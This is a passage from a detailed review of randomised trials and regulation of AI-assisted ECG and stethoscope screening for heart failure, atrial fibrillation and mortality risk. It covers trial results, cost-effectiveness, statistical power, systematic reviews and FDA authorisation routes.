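Three of the five extra diagnoses were in flagged patients. The other two were in patients the network had not flagged, for whom clinicians received no email. Alerts might have made clinicians think more about heart failure, but they ordered echocardiograms for almost the same share of unflagged patients in both groups (17.3% and 17.0%). Chance probably contributed to the extra diagnoses in unflagged patients, so the effect of the alerts may be nearer to one extra diagnosis per 330 patients.

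With alerts, the share of flagged patients with a new diagnosis rose from 14.5% to 19.5%, and the share who had an echocardiogram rose from 38.1% to 49.6%. About 43% of the extra scans showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% of scans of flagged patients in the comparison group, whose doctors did not see the flag. This suggests that many of the 30 flagged patients per 1,000 who had no scan even with alerts also had the condition. If only one in five did, that would be six more cases, twice as many as the alerts added among flagged patients.

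### Why half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians who had received EAGLE's alerts, drawn from the five teams that had followed the advice most often and the five that had followed it least often. Both groups raised much the same points, so the interviews identify obstacles to following the advice but don't explain why some teams followed it more often.

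Some clinicians had good medical reasons to ignore a flag. One flagged patient had end-stage liver failure, and others needed cancer treatment first. Some flagged patients had known heart disease, and one clinician began to disregard the alerts after a couple of such cases. Clinicians also did not know whether to repeat the echocardiogram for patients who had already had one.

Other obstacles came from the way the alerts arrived. The email was not linked to the patient's record and did not coincide with an appointment, so acting on it could mean what one clinician called "an extra half an hour phone call". It always went to the primary care clinician, even if an emergency department had ordered the ECG or a cardiologist was already treating the patient. Clinicians who did nothing received reminders, which irritated them and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with. Most clinicians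 had forgotten their training by the time the first alert came, and they rarely opened the full report.

Clinicians also worried about cost. One described telling a patient, after a scan costing several thousand dollars, that their heart was normal. Others found it hard to phone patients who felt well and say they might have heart failure, based on a computer's score that the clinicians could not explain.

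Better software would remove few of these obstacles. A hospital could send the alert during the visit to whoever ordered the ECG, and leave out patients who had a recent echocardiogram. Barry and colleagues did not count how often each reason applied, so nobody knows how many more scans these changes would produce.

### The cost of screening

Thao and colleagues used EAGLE's results to estimate the software's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. A QALY is one year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. They took the number of scans and diagnoses from EAGLE and simulated everything after that, including heart failure, deaths and lifetime costs. The software added $386 in costs and 0.014 QALYs per patient, or about five days in full health. That is $27,858 per QALY, well below the $100,000 they took as the limit of good value.

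Doubling the assumed software cost of $50 per ECG would raise the estimate only to about $31,000. The estimate depends far more on the assumed benefit of treatment, which EAGLE did not measure.

The estimated benefit also seems too large. Only people with a low ejection fraction can gain from having it detected, and their average gain in the simulation is 0.05 QALYs. For the average across all patients to reach 0.014, more than a quarter would need to have the condition, but doctors found an ejection fraction of 40% or less in under 1% of patients. If 3% had it, more than the 1.4% to 2.2% that Thao and colleagues cite for the general population, the average gain would be 0.0015 QALYs. At the same extra cost, the software would cost about $257,000 per QALY.

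The reported gain of 2.19 QALYs per person for flagged patients alone has a similar problem. The paper lists the same lifetime cost and QALYs for these patients with AI-ECG as for the average patient without it in the main analysis, so a copying error seems likely. The $27,858 is therefore weak evidence that screening is good value.

### Pregnant women in Nigeria and hospital patients in Taiwan

Screening should find more cases where the condition is common and easy to miss. Weakness of the heart muscle around childbirth affects about 1 in 96 deliveries in Nigeria, the highest reported rate in the world, and its symptoms resemble those of a normal pregnancy. In *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,232 women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year, recruited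 at six Nigerian hospitals. Staff recorded a 12-lead ECG from each woman in the screening group and also used a digital stethoscope with electrodes and a microphone. Neural networks analysed both kinds of recording for signs of a low ejection fraction.

Screening with the stethoscope found an ejection fraction below 50% in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), while usual care found it in 12 of 608 (2.0%). That is one extra diagnosis for every 47 women screened. The 12-lead ECG found it in 20 women (3.4%), and chance could explain the difference from usual care (odds ratio 1.75, interval 0.85 to 3.62). The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the stethoscope than for the 12-lead ECG.

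The stethoscope found more cases but also raised many false alarms. Staff recorded from three positions, and a positive result from any one flagged the woman. At the first visit, this flagged 122 of 580 women, and 22 of those flagged had the condition. Recording from a single position, with the stethoscope at an angle across the upper chest, flagged 65 women and found 20 cases. A hospital with few echocardiogram machines might well prefer the single position.

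The design also favoured screening. Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the start, whatever the software's result, and the researchers counted a case only if the software had flagged it. Women in the comparison group had the scan only if a doctor ordered it, and some may have had to pay. The trial therefore tested the software combined with a guaranteed scan. If only half of the flagged women had been scanned, as in EAGLE, screening might have found about 12 cases, no more than usual care did. More women died in the screening group (12 against 3). Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that closer contact with those women and their families may have led to more complete reporting of deaths.

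Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested alerts on 13,631 inpatients in Taipei whose doctors were not cardiologists. They randomised patients by medical record number, so a doctor could receive alerts for some patients and not others. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 1.5% of patients with alerts and 1.1% without, a difference of one extra diagnosis per 250 patients.

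Unlike EAGLE's clinicians, these doctors did not order more echocardiograms. Of the flagged patients, 37% had one in the alert group and 43% in the comparison group, but the scans found a low ejection fraction more often in the alert group (34.2% against 20.2%). Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists, who chose patients more carefully. Consultations were more common in the alert group (29.3% of flagged patients against 23.5%). But among patients who had no consultation, scans also found a low ejection fraction more often in the alert group (32% against 18%), which is harder to explain. Doctors cannot tell from a flag alone which flagged patients are ill, so the difference may partly be chance.

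The change of endpoint is a more serious weakness. The original registry entry specified 84,000 patients at several hospitals and an endpoint of an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days. Tsai and colleagues changed the endpoint to 50% or less within 30 days, ran the trial at one hospital, and updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patient's ECG. They disclose and explain the change. But among flagged patients, scans found an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 15 with alerts and 17 without, so the original endpoint might have shown a smaller effect or none. Some of the "new" diagnoses may not be new, because the trial excluded only patients with a low ejection fraction in the previous 180 days.

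| Trial | Recording | New diagnoses, usual care | New diagnoses, with AI | Patients per extra diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 12-lead ECG | 1.6% | 2.1% | 200 |
| Taipei inpatients | 12-lead ECG | 1.1% | 1.5% | 250 |
| Nigeria | Stethoscope | 2.0% | 4.1% | 47 |
| Nigeria | 12-lead ECG | 2.0% | 3.4% | 70 (may be chance) |

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the three trials and found 36% more diagnoses with AI-ECG (interval 12% to 64%), or one extra per 204 patients. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in their table. Low seems more accurate, given the guaranteed scans in Nigeria and the changed endpoint in Taipei.

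Two of their calculations also undervalue EAGLE. They reduced its weight as if it had randomised 45 clinics instead of 120 teams. They also report that about 19.5% of flagged patients who were scanned had a low ejection fraction, but that is the share of all flagged patients, and the share among those scanned was 39%. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found no new trials with results and two that had not yet reported, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT.

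### Alerts for atrial fibrillation

A cardiologist can see atrial fibrillation on an ECG recorded during an episode, but other doctors may miss it or leave it untreated. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a trial that randomised 233 non-cardiologists at two Taiwanese hospitals. Doctors in the alert group received a message when a network detected atrial fibrillation in a patient who was at risk of stroke, had not been diagnosed with it before and was not taking anticoagulants.

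The network detected atrial fibrillation in 275 of the 8,857 patients in the alert group and 245 of the 8,960 in the comparison group. Within 90 days of leaving hospital, 23.3% of these patients in the alert group had an anticoagulant prescription, compared with 12.0% in the comparison group. That is one extra prescription for every nine patients with detected atrial fibrillation, or about one per 285 patients screened. Doctors also diagnosed atrial fibrillation more often in the alert group (hazard ratio 1.40), but the groups did not differ significantly in strokes or deaths.

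More than three-quarters of the flagged patients still had no anticoagulant. Some were probably at high risk of bleeding, and some flags were probably wrong. A prescription is a riskier endpoint than an echocardiogram, because a prescription that follows a false alarm, like the 12 in the Swedish primary care study, counts as a success. Having a cardiologist review the ECG before the alert goes out would prevent most of these prescriptions.

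A cardiologist reading the same ECG cannot confirm a network's prediction of atrial fibrillation when the rhythm is normal. BEAGLE, a US study, tested this kind of prediction by having patients wear a heart monitor for several weeks. The monitor found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the people the network had flagged. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a patient can have an episode after returning the monitor. BEAGLE also compared its patients with others in usual care to estimate how many extra cases this approach finds. It did not randomise them, so any difference could partly reflect the kind of person who agrees to wear a monitor.

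### TRICORDER

The Nigerian researchers made sure every woman in the screening group had the test, whereas British researchers gave general practitioners the same model of stethoscope, the Eko DUO, and let them decide when to use it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 practices with 1.55 million registered patients. Staff at 96 practices received stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 practices worked as usual. The device records a single-lead ECG and heart sounds for 15 seconds, and its software gives a yes-or-no answer for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease.

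After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in practices without them (interval 0.86 to 1.02). The interval runs from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. This is the intention-to-treat result, which compares all the practices as randomised, whether or not they used the device. The stethoscopes did not change how often doctors first diagnosed heart failure in hospital instead of in the community. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant gain for atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

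Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients a GP had examined with the stethoscope against similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure 2.33 times as often, atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often and valve disease 1.92 times as often. The researchers presented this analysis at a conference in August 2025. The Guardian reported that patients examined with the tool were twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, and the BBC also covered the result as a success. The trial had already finished by then, so the later, less favourable result came from a different analysis rather than from new patients.

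The second comparison cannot replace the first because GPs chose whom to examine. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, the examined patients had breathlessness, tiredness or swollen legs, all possible signs of heart failure. The comparison patients needed only to have seen a GP in person, for any reason. If, for example, 2% of patients with these symptoms and 0.5% of other patients were diagnosed with heart failure within a year, the examined group would have four times the rate of diagnosis even if nobody had used the stethoscope.

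The researchers matched patients on the characteristics in their records, which removes some of this difference. But GPs do not record everything that leads them to use a stethoscope, and the researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients. Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who writes StatsChat, concludes that the comparison no longer provides randomised evidence. The stethoscope may well have helped some of these patients, but how much is unknown.

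Low use is the usual explanation for the null result. GPs did 12,725 examinations with the device, equal to 1.8% of the registered patients. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of practices stopped using it or used it rarely. One of the researchers, quoted in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, said the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with the practices' record systems. EAGLE's clinicians had made similar complaints about the emails.

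Low use cannot be the whole explanation, though, because practices used the device more than the protocol had assumed. Kelshiker and colleagues had planned for at least 60 patients per practice a year, and the average was about 133 examinations. They hoped to detect a rise from about 17 to 22 heart failure diagnoses per practice, which would have required one extra diagnosis for every 12 people examined if each practice examined 60. EAGLE found one extra diagnosis for every 200. At that rate, 133 examinations would add less than one diagnosis to the 14 or so made in each practice, a rise of about 5%. Examining patients with symptoms should lead to a larger rise, but Kelshiker and colleagues found no sign of even a small one.

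The endpoint also made a benefit harder to detect, because it included every type of heart failure, while the software can detect only the type with weak pumping. The researchers counted all types because GPs record the subtypes inconsistently. TRICORDER is therefore weak evidence about the stethoscope's accuracy, but good evidence that handing out the device and training staff once does not increase detection of heart failure across a population.

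### Earlier diagnosis against overdiagnosis

Earlier diagnosis helps a patient only if treatment then prevents harm. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. A trial that measures success by the number of diagnoses counts overdiagnoses as successes along with the diagnoses that help patients.

Thao and colleagues report that in EAGLE, 0.9% of patients with alerts and 0.6% without had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The underlying counts give about one extra case per 400 patients, so only about half of the extra diagnoses were this serious. The rest were of ejection fractions between 41% and 50%, which Thao and colleagues did not count as low when they estimated the benefit of treatment.

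Under their assumptions, about 40 in 100 people with an ejection fraction of 40% or less develop heart failure within five years if untreated, and about 28 do if treated. Treatment therefore prevents heart failure in about 12 of every 100 people. Another 28 develop it anyway, and the other 60 take drugs for five years although they would not have developed it in that time without them. Doctors would need to screen about 3,400 patients to prevent one case of heart failure in five years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody would otherwise have found the low ejection fraction during those years.

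The burden of extra testing was small in EAGLE. For every 1,000 patients, alerts led to about seven more scans of flagged patients, four of which showed a normal ejection fraction. Total echocardiograms rose by 10 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. An echocardiogram is painless, but Thao and colleagues estimate that each one costs about $1,800. EAGLE's clinicians also feared that extra orders would delay scans for patients who needed them more urgently. Higher compliance would increase both the benefit and the burden. If every flagged patient had a scan, the hospital would do 30 more scans per 1,000 patients.

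Screening for low ejection fraction looks worthwhile where echocardiograms are easy to get, because a scan corrects a false alarm before treatment starts and the drugs are inexpensive. The case for screening for atrial fibrillation is weaker, because the treatment is riskier and the TRICORDER protocol describes the evidence on whether screening prevents strokes and deaths as mixed.

### The EchoNext trials

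EchoNext screens for a wider range of heart disease than the networks in these trials. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that doctors might have found about 2,000 more people with structural heart disease if every patient EchoNext flagged during its silent run had received an echocardiogram. The true number is probably lower, because doctors had seen no need to scan these patients.

A randomised trial at the Montreal Heart Institute, HEART-AI (NCT06462989), tests whether showing doctors EchoNext's result speeds up diagnosis. It began in April 2025 and aims to include 16,160 patients, according to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry. The patients are new referrals whom no specialist has yet formally assessed. For half of them, the doctor sees EchoNext's score and a recommendation on how urgently to scan the heart. The platform hides both for the other half. The primary outcome is the time from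 the first ECG that a doctor opens on the platform to a diagnosis by echocardiogram or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

This design suits a hospital with a waiting list. Even if the number of scans is fixed, the software can shorten the wait for people with heart disease by moving them ahead of people without it. But flagged patients might also move ahead of patients in the comparison group, and the trial would overstate the benefit because the comparison group would wait longer. Doctors who see patients from both groups could also learn from the scores, which would shrink the measured benefit.

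The registry entry listed January 2026 as the completion date for the main measurements and January 2027 for the whole study. No results had appeared by early December 2026. EchoNext's developers have also launched a trial in eight emergency departments.

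## Testing whether patients live longer

Trials that count diagnoses or minutes saved can't establish whether patients live longer. One completed trial of AI-ECG had death from any cause within 90 days as its primary outcome. The trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), warned doctors in Taiwan when a neural network predicted that a patient was likely to die.

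### An alert about the risk of death

Developers trained the network in this trial to predict death from any cause, not to name a heart condition, and it gives each new ECG a risk score. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a patient at the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier population. The trial's emergency and ward patients were sicker than that population, so the network flagged 8.8% of them instead of 5%.

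If the AI flagged someone in the alert group, the attending physician received a text message within minutes. The message warned of high mortality risk, asked the physician to "intensively attend to patient's conditions" and linked to the ECG, according to the Syfrah (2021) copy of the registry entry. It gave no diagnosis and recommended no treatment. Chin Lin, the lead researcher, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that nobody knew what doctors should do after such an alert. The researchers therefore asked doctors to take the alert seriously and choose the care themselves. Physicians could look up unflagged patients' scores in the record but got no message about them.

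The trial involved 39 attending physicians in the emergency and inpatient departments of an academic hospital and a community hospital. The researchers randomised patients individually, 8,001 to the alert group and 7,964 to usual care, so the same physician could treat patients from both groups. Patients did not know their group, but physicians did. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the network also scored the usual-care group's ECGs, but physicians saw those scores only after the trial.

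Physicians received few alerts. The network flagged 709 patients in the alert group over about four and a half months, or about one a week for each physician.

### Deaths within 90 days

By day 90, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the comparison group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (interval 0.70 to 0.99). The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

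| | With alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8,001 | 7,964 |
| Deaths | 288 (3.6%) | 342 (4.3%) |
| Flagged patients | 709 | 688 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 113 (16.0%) | 158 (23.0%) |
| Cardiac deaths among flagged patients | 1 or 2 (0.2%) | 16 or 17 (2.4%) |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 175 (2.4%) | 184 (2.5%) |

About 45 of the 54 fewer deaths were among flagged patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.90). Any benefit from the alerts should appear in this group, because physicians received no message about other patients. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference in effect between flagged and unflagged patients (p = 0.026).

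The difference of 0.7 percentage points amounts to one death averted for every 143 patients who had an ECG, or one for every 14 patients flagged. The first figure is very uncertain, because the interval for the hazard ratio is compatible with about 80 to 2,300 patients per death averted.

In the comparison group, where nobody acted on the network's predictions, the network flagged 158 of the 342 patients who died, a sensitivity of 46%, and 23% of the patients it flagged died. More than half of the deaths were among patients who would not have triggered an alert, which limits how many deaths even a perfect response to the alerts could prevent.

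### How many patients a mortality trial needs

Death within 90 days is uncommon even among hospital patients, so a trial needs many patients to detect a small change in the death rate. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (80% power). For death rates of 4.3% and 3.6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0759 ÷ 0.000049, or about 12,100 patients per group.

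The Taiwanese trial had about 8,000 patients per group, which gave it a 62% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 points, the size it found. Its result is statistically significant, but significant results from a trial this small tend to be too large, because only differences of at least 0.6 points reach significance. If alerts really lower mortality by 0.35 points, half as much as the trial found, a trial of this size would miss the benefit about four times in five and overstate it by at least 70% in the cases where it reached significance. Reliably detecting a 0.35-point difference would take about 51,000 patients per group.

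The result would also have lost statistical significance with only three to eight more deaths in the alert group, depending on the method of analysis.

The result for flagged patients is more reliable because so many of them die. Detecting a fall in mortality from 23% to 16% takes about 500 flagged patients per group, and the trial had about 700. A future trial could therefore be much smaller if it randomised only patients the network had already flagged. Detecting an effect half as large as the one in Taiwan would take about 2,100 flagged patients per group. If the network flagged patients at the same rate as in Taiwan, hospitals would have to screen about 49,000 people to fill both groups, but would need to follow up only 4,300.

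### What could have saved the patients

After an alert, physicians were more likely to send the patient to intensive care (hazard ratio 1.40, interval 1.06 to 1.85) and to order an echocardiogram (hazard ratio 1.36, interval 1.15 to 1.61), according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025). A conference abstract from the trial team, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality* (Lin, Lin and Liu), also reports more treatment for abnormal rhythms and more blood tests for electrolytes such as potassium.

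More intensive care alone probably can't account for the result. The width of the interval for intensive care admission implies that roughly 12% to 15% of flagged patients in the comparison group went to intensive care, and 17% to 20% in the alert group. That is about five more admissions and seven fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients. Even if every extra admission had saved a life, earlier admission, other treatment or chance would have to explain the other two deaths avoided.

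The most striking finding is the fall in cardiac deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.07, and Chin Lin called the results "shocking". But that estimate is based on only one or two cardiac deaths in one group and 16 or 17 in the other, and its confidence interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56. Cardiac deaths also account for only about a third of the difference in deaths among flagged patients, and the remaining difference of 30 or so deaths was from other causes. Closer attention could plausibly save people with a severe infection, but it would seldom keep someone with advanced cancer alive.

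The score is a broad measure of illness. In the comparison group, flagged patients were more likely to die of heart attacks, but also of cancer and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Of the other patient data the researchers examined, the score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a points system for spotting patients who are getting worse.

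Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit might have less to do with the predictions than with the extra time and testing that doctors gave some patients. The benefit would still be real, because the alerts prompted the extra care, but an ECG network might not be necessary to produce it. A warning based on heart rate and blood pressure might have worked as well, and the trial had no group that received one.

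Other evidence makes that possibility credible. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system at 19 US hospitals that used vital signs, laboratory results and other records, but no ECG network. Nurses reviewed the scores remotely and called a rapid response team when necessary. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet installed the system. The study was not randomised, so some of the difference may reflect which hospitals installed the system first.

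Having the same physicians treat both groups could have reduced the measured benefit because of the learning effect that leads other researchers to randomise whole teams. It could also have exaggerated the benefit, because intensive-care beds and physicians' time are limited. If a flagged patient in the alert group took a bed that would otherwise have gone to an equally sick patient in the comparison group, the result would include the first patient's benefit without showing that the alert had harmed the second. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this but require many more patients.

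Chin Lin thinks the alerts help patients whose illness is not obvious, because doctors already give intensive care to those with clear critical symptoms. He also notes that unflagged patients did equally well in both groups, which is some reassurance that physicians did not neglect them. According to the trial paper, it is still unclear exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, Topol called the trial a major milestone and compared the benefit for flagged patients favourably with that of cholesterol-lowering statins. He said the trial's main limitation was the unclear mechanism. DeepLearning.AI concluded in its summary that the system "unambiguously saved lives", which is too strong a claim when the confidence interval reaches 0.99.

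Chin Lin also told Merschel that AI is "much better than doctors" at identifying early signs of death. The trial can't support that claim because it compared care with and without alerts, not the network's predictions with doctors' predictions. It also doesn't show that software that reads ECGs as a cardiologist would, by naming rhythms or heart attacks, prevents deaths.

The trial had public funding, but 13 of its 16 authors may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the network. Their institution has licensed it to the computer manufacturer Quanta.

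### The cost of averting a death

A cost analysis of the trial, which *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* summarises, put the extra cost at $59,500 per death averted. The interval around that estimate runs from −$4,657, at which the alerts would save money as well as lives, to $385,950. With one death averted per 143 patients, $59,500 per death averted is about $420 for each patient in the alert group.

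There is no accepted limit for the cost of averting a death, so the analysts derived a range of $232,638 to $398,808 from what Taiwan is willing to pay for a QALY. The alerts reached a 95% chance of being good value only at a limit of $409,321, just above that range. They are probably worth the money in Taiwan if the mortality benefit is real, but the analysis is subject to all the uncertainty about that benefit.

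The cost per year of life also depends on how long the survivors live. The trial followed patients for only 90 days, so someone who would have died on day 80 but instead died on day 100 counts as a death averted. At $59,500 per death averted, the cost per year of life would be about $12,000 if survivors lived another five years on average, and about $119,000 if they lived another six months.

### How reviewers grade the evidence

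Three systematic reviews of AI trials, published in 2025 and 2026, include this trial or cover its field. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues wrote the most favourable one, which covers 11 randomised trials of AI in heart care published up to November 2024, six of them using ECGs. They reported that five of the 11 improved clinical event outcomes.

Hadida Barzilai and colleagues define outcomes that matter to patients broadly, including early diagnosis and adherence to treatment alongside death and hospital admission. They assessed the trials with QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. It doesn't cover whether researchers changed their endpoint or whether physicians treated the groups differently for other reasons. They added a check on funding and conflicts of interest, and rated seven of the 11 trials at moderate to high risk on it. They report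 no significant difference in ARISE's secondary clinical outcomes, which conflicts with the fall in cardiac deaths that another review attributes to the trial.

Ong, Johnson and Leeson, in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026), searched more recently and found 31 randomised trials. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their primary endpoint, but these endpoints were mostly intermediate measures, such as steps in care, rather than patients' health. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias, and about two-thirds followed patients for less than a year. Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of evidence as low or very low for every outcome, using GRADE, a standard system whose other two ratings are moderate and high.

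In the meta-analysis, software that analyses heart images had the clearest benefit for patients' health, reducing major cardiac events by 26% (interval 4% to 42%). Pooled trials of AI-ECG for detecting heart failure showed no significant effect (risk ratio 1.22, interval 0.70 to 2.14). Results varied so much between these trials that a hospital can infer little from the average about what to expect.

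Taj and colleagues reviewed AI that advised clinicians in general adult medicine, not only cardiology. They found nine studies, including three of AI-ECG. They rated the mortality trial at low risk of bias but the certainty of evidence about patients' outcomes as low. Both ratings can be right because risk of bias concerns how researchers ran a trial, while certainty also depends on how much evidence there is and how widely it applies. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised. All nine came from the United States, Taiwan or Thailand.

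Taj and colleagues also criticize the mortality trial because its benefit was concentrated in flagged patients, which seems too harsh. A subgroup result is suspect when researchers search through many subgroups and report the one that looks best, but here the researchers specified the subgroup in advance, and only those patients could trigger an alert. Better reasons for caution are the trial's wide confidence interval and the fact that it was run in only one country.

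The three reviews differ in tone mostly because the reviewers counted different outcomes as success. All three include several trials with positive results for faster diagnosis, but the randomised evidence on whether AI-ECG reduces deaths comes essentially from one trial.

### Looking for a second result

Taj and colleagues searched up to the end of May 2026 and found no other randomised trial with death as its primary endpoint. In the closest study, from the same research group, Tsai and colleagues tested alerts for a low ejection fraction and also recorded deaths among their 13,631 inpatients. Within 30 days, 4.3% had died with alerts and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17), and there was no difference among flagged patients either.

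This result is not a failure to replicate the mortality trial, because the alert concerned a different condition and drugs for a weak heart are unlikely to prevent many deaths within 30 days. The interval also includes a 16% reduction, nearly as large as the mortality trial's 17%. But flagged patients in the alert group saw cardiologists more often, and no fewer of them died, which is modest evidence against the idea that any alert that draws attention to a patient will save lives.

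A true replication would test the mortality alert outside Taiwan, with researchers who have no stake in it. If it randomised only flagged patients and gave a third group an equal number of warnings based on vital signs, it could also test whether the ECG adds anything beyond vital signs. The original hospitals may find it hard to repeat the trial. By November 2023, five months before the full results appeared, 14 Taiwanese military hospitals were already using the system, and doctors who rely on an alert are unlikely to agree to lose it for half of their patients.

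The nearest large trial to measure deaths is DIFOCCULT-3, but it combines them with readmissions, which may dominate the result. Fewer readmissions would benefit patients and hospitals but would not by themselves show that patients lived longer, so the investigators will need to report deaths separately.

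## Approving, installing and monitoring a system

ECG software can go on sale without evidence that it improves patients' health. Regulators ask whether it does what the maker claims at an acceptable risk, and an accuracy test can be enough to satisfy them. Hospitals are mostly left to find out what happens when their own doctors use it.

### What the FDA asks for before sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. It can authorise the first product of a new type with low or moderate risk through a route called De Novo, in which it also writes rules for the whole type. Makers of later products use a simpler route, called 510(k), and show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

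Viz HCM, a neural network that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an inherited thickening of the heart muscle), went through the FDA's De Novo pathway. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists the rules for this type of device. The maker must test the software on patients from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data, and report results for each site, demographic group and type of ECG machine. It must also check that users understand the output, and warn them not to skip further tests just because the software didn't flag a patient. The rules don't require evidence that the software benefits patients.

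The rules set no minimum accuracy. Viz HCM found 68.4% of the 291 people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in its test, which used records from two Boston hospitals and one in nearby Salem. The FDA calculated that if one person in 500 had the disease, 13.7% of flags would be correct. It accepted this because follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to diagnose. Its reasoning about missed cases is weaker. It calls them the primary risk but cites the software's high specificity (99.1%) as the answer, even though high specificity only limits false alarms.

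### EchoNext

In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared EchoNext as substantially equivalent to Viz HCM. Its maker, Pathwai, trades as Pathway Labs. NewYork-Presbyterian names EchoNext's lead developer, Pierre Elias, as a founder of the company. Pathwai submitted results from 102,219 patients at four health systems in the United States and Canada. All the patients had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG. Sensitivity for structural heart disease was 73.7% and specificity was 75.2%.

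Viz HCM flagged fewer than 1 in 100 people without the disease it is meant to detect, while EchoNext flagged about 1 in 4. Equivalence means that a product has the same intended use and raises no new questions of safety, not that it is equally accurate.

EchoNext also reports six specific forms of disease, and it met the criteria Pathwai had set in advance for each. The published summary omits the criteria, but they can't all have been demanding, because EchoNext missed more than half of the patients with severe thickening of the left ventricle and 45% of those with a narrowed aortic valve.

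EchoNext's PPV for structural heart disease was 61.6% in test patients, 34.8% of whom had the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 25%. The number of flags is also hard to predict. With a specificity of 75.2%, EchoNext should flag at least about a quarter of any group, but in the developers' silent run it flagged only about 9% of people who had never had an echocardiogram. Either those people had much more normal ECGs than the test patients, or the threshold has changed.

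The FDA cleared EchoNext for use in adults without pacemakers "in parallel to the standard of care". Doctors may not rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis, or to rule out the need for follow-up. The last restriction matters because about 15% of the people EchoNext did not flag in the test had structural heart disease. A hospital that moved unflagged patients to the back of the queue for echocardiograms would come close to violating that restriction.

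Elias's department, Columbia DBMI, calls clearance the "final major hurdle" to widespread use of EchoNext in *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. That may be true commercially, but the trials testing whether EchoNext speeds up diagnosis have not yet reported results.

### Queen of Hearts

Queen of Hearts went through the FDA's De Novo pathway because no equivalent device was on sale. Powerful Medical (2026) announced the decision in September as the first FDA authorisation of AI-ECG for detecting acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. Under this wording, a cardiologist reviews the case after the alert and before the patient goes to the catheter laboratory. The company says in *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts AI ECG* that clinicians remain responsible for the final decision.

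The authorisation covers only the heart-attack module of the PMcardio app. The other modules remain investigational in the United States, so hospitals there must make sure their staff know which of the app's readings they may use in routine care.

The company also has some evidence beyond accuracy. In DIFOCCULT-3, doctors on OMI days opened blocked arteries nearly five hours sooner in patients without typical ST elevation, according to Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025). The company presents this as confirmation of clinical impact, but the app was only one part of those doctors' approach, and the trial's main result is still to come.

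### What Medicare pays for

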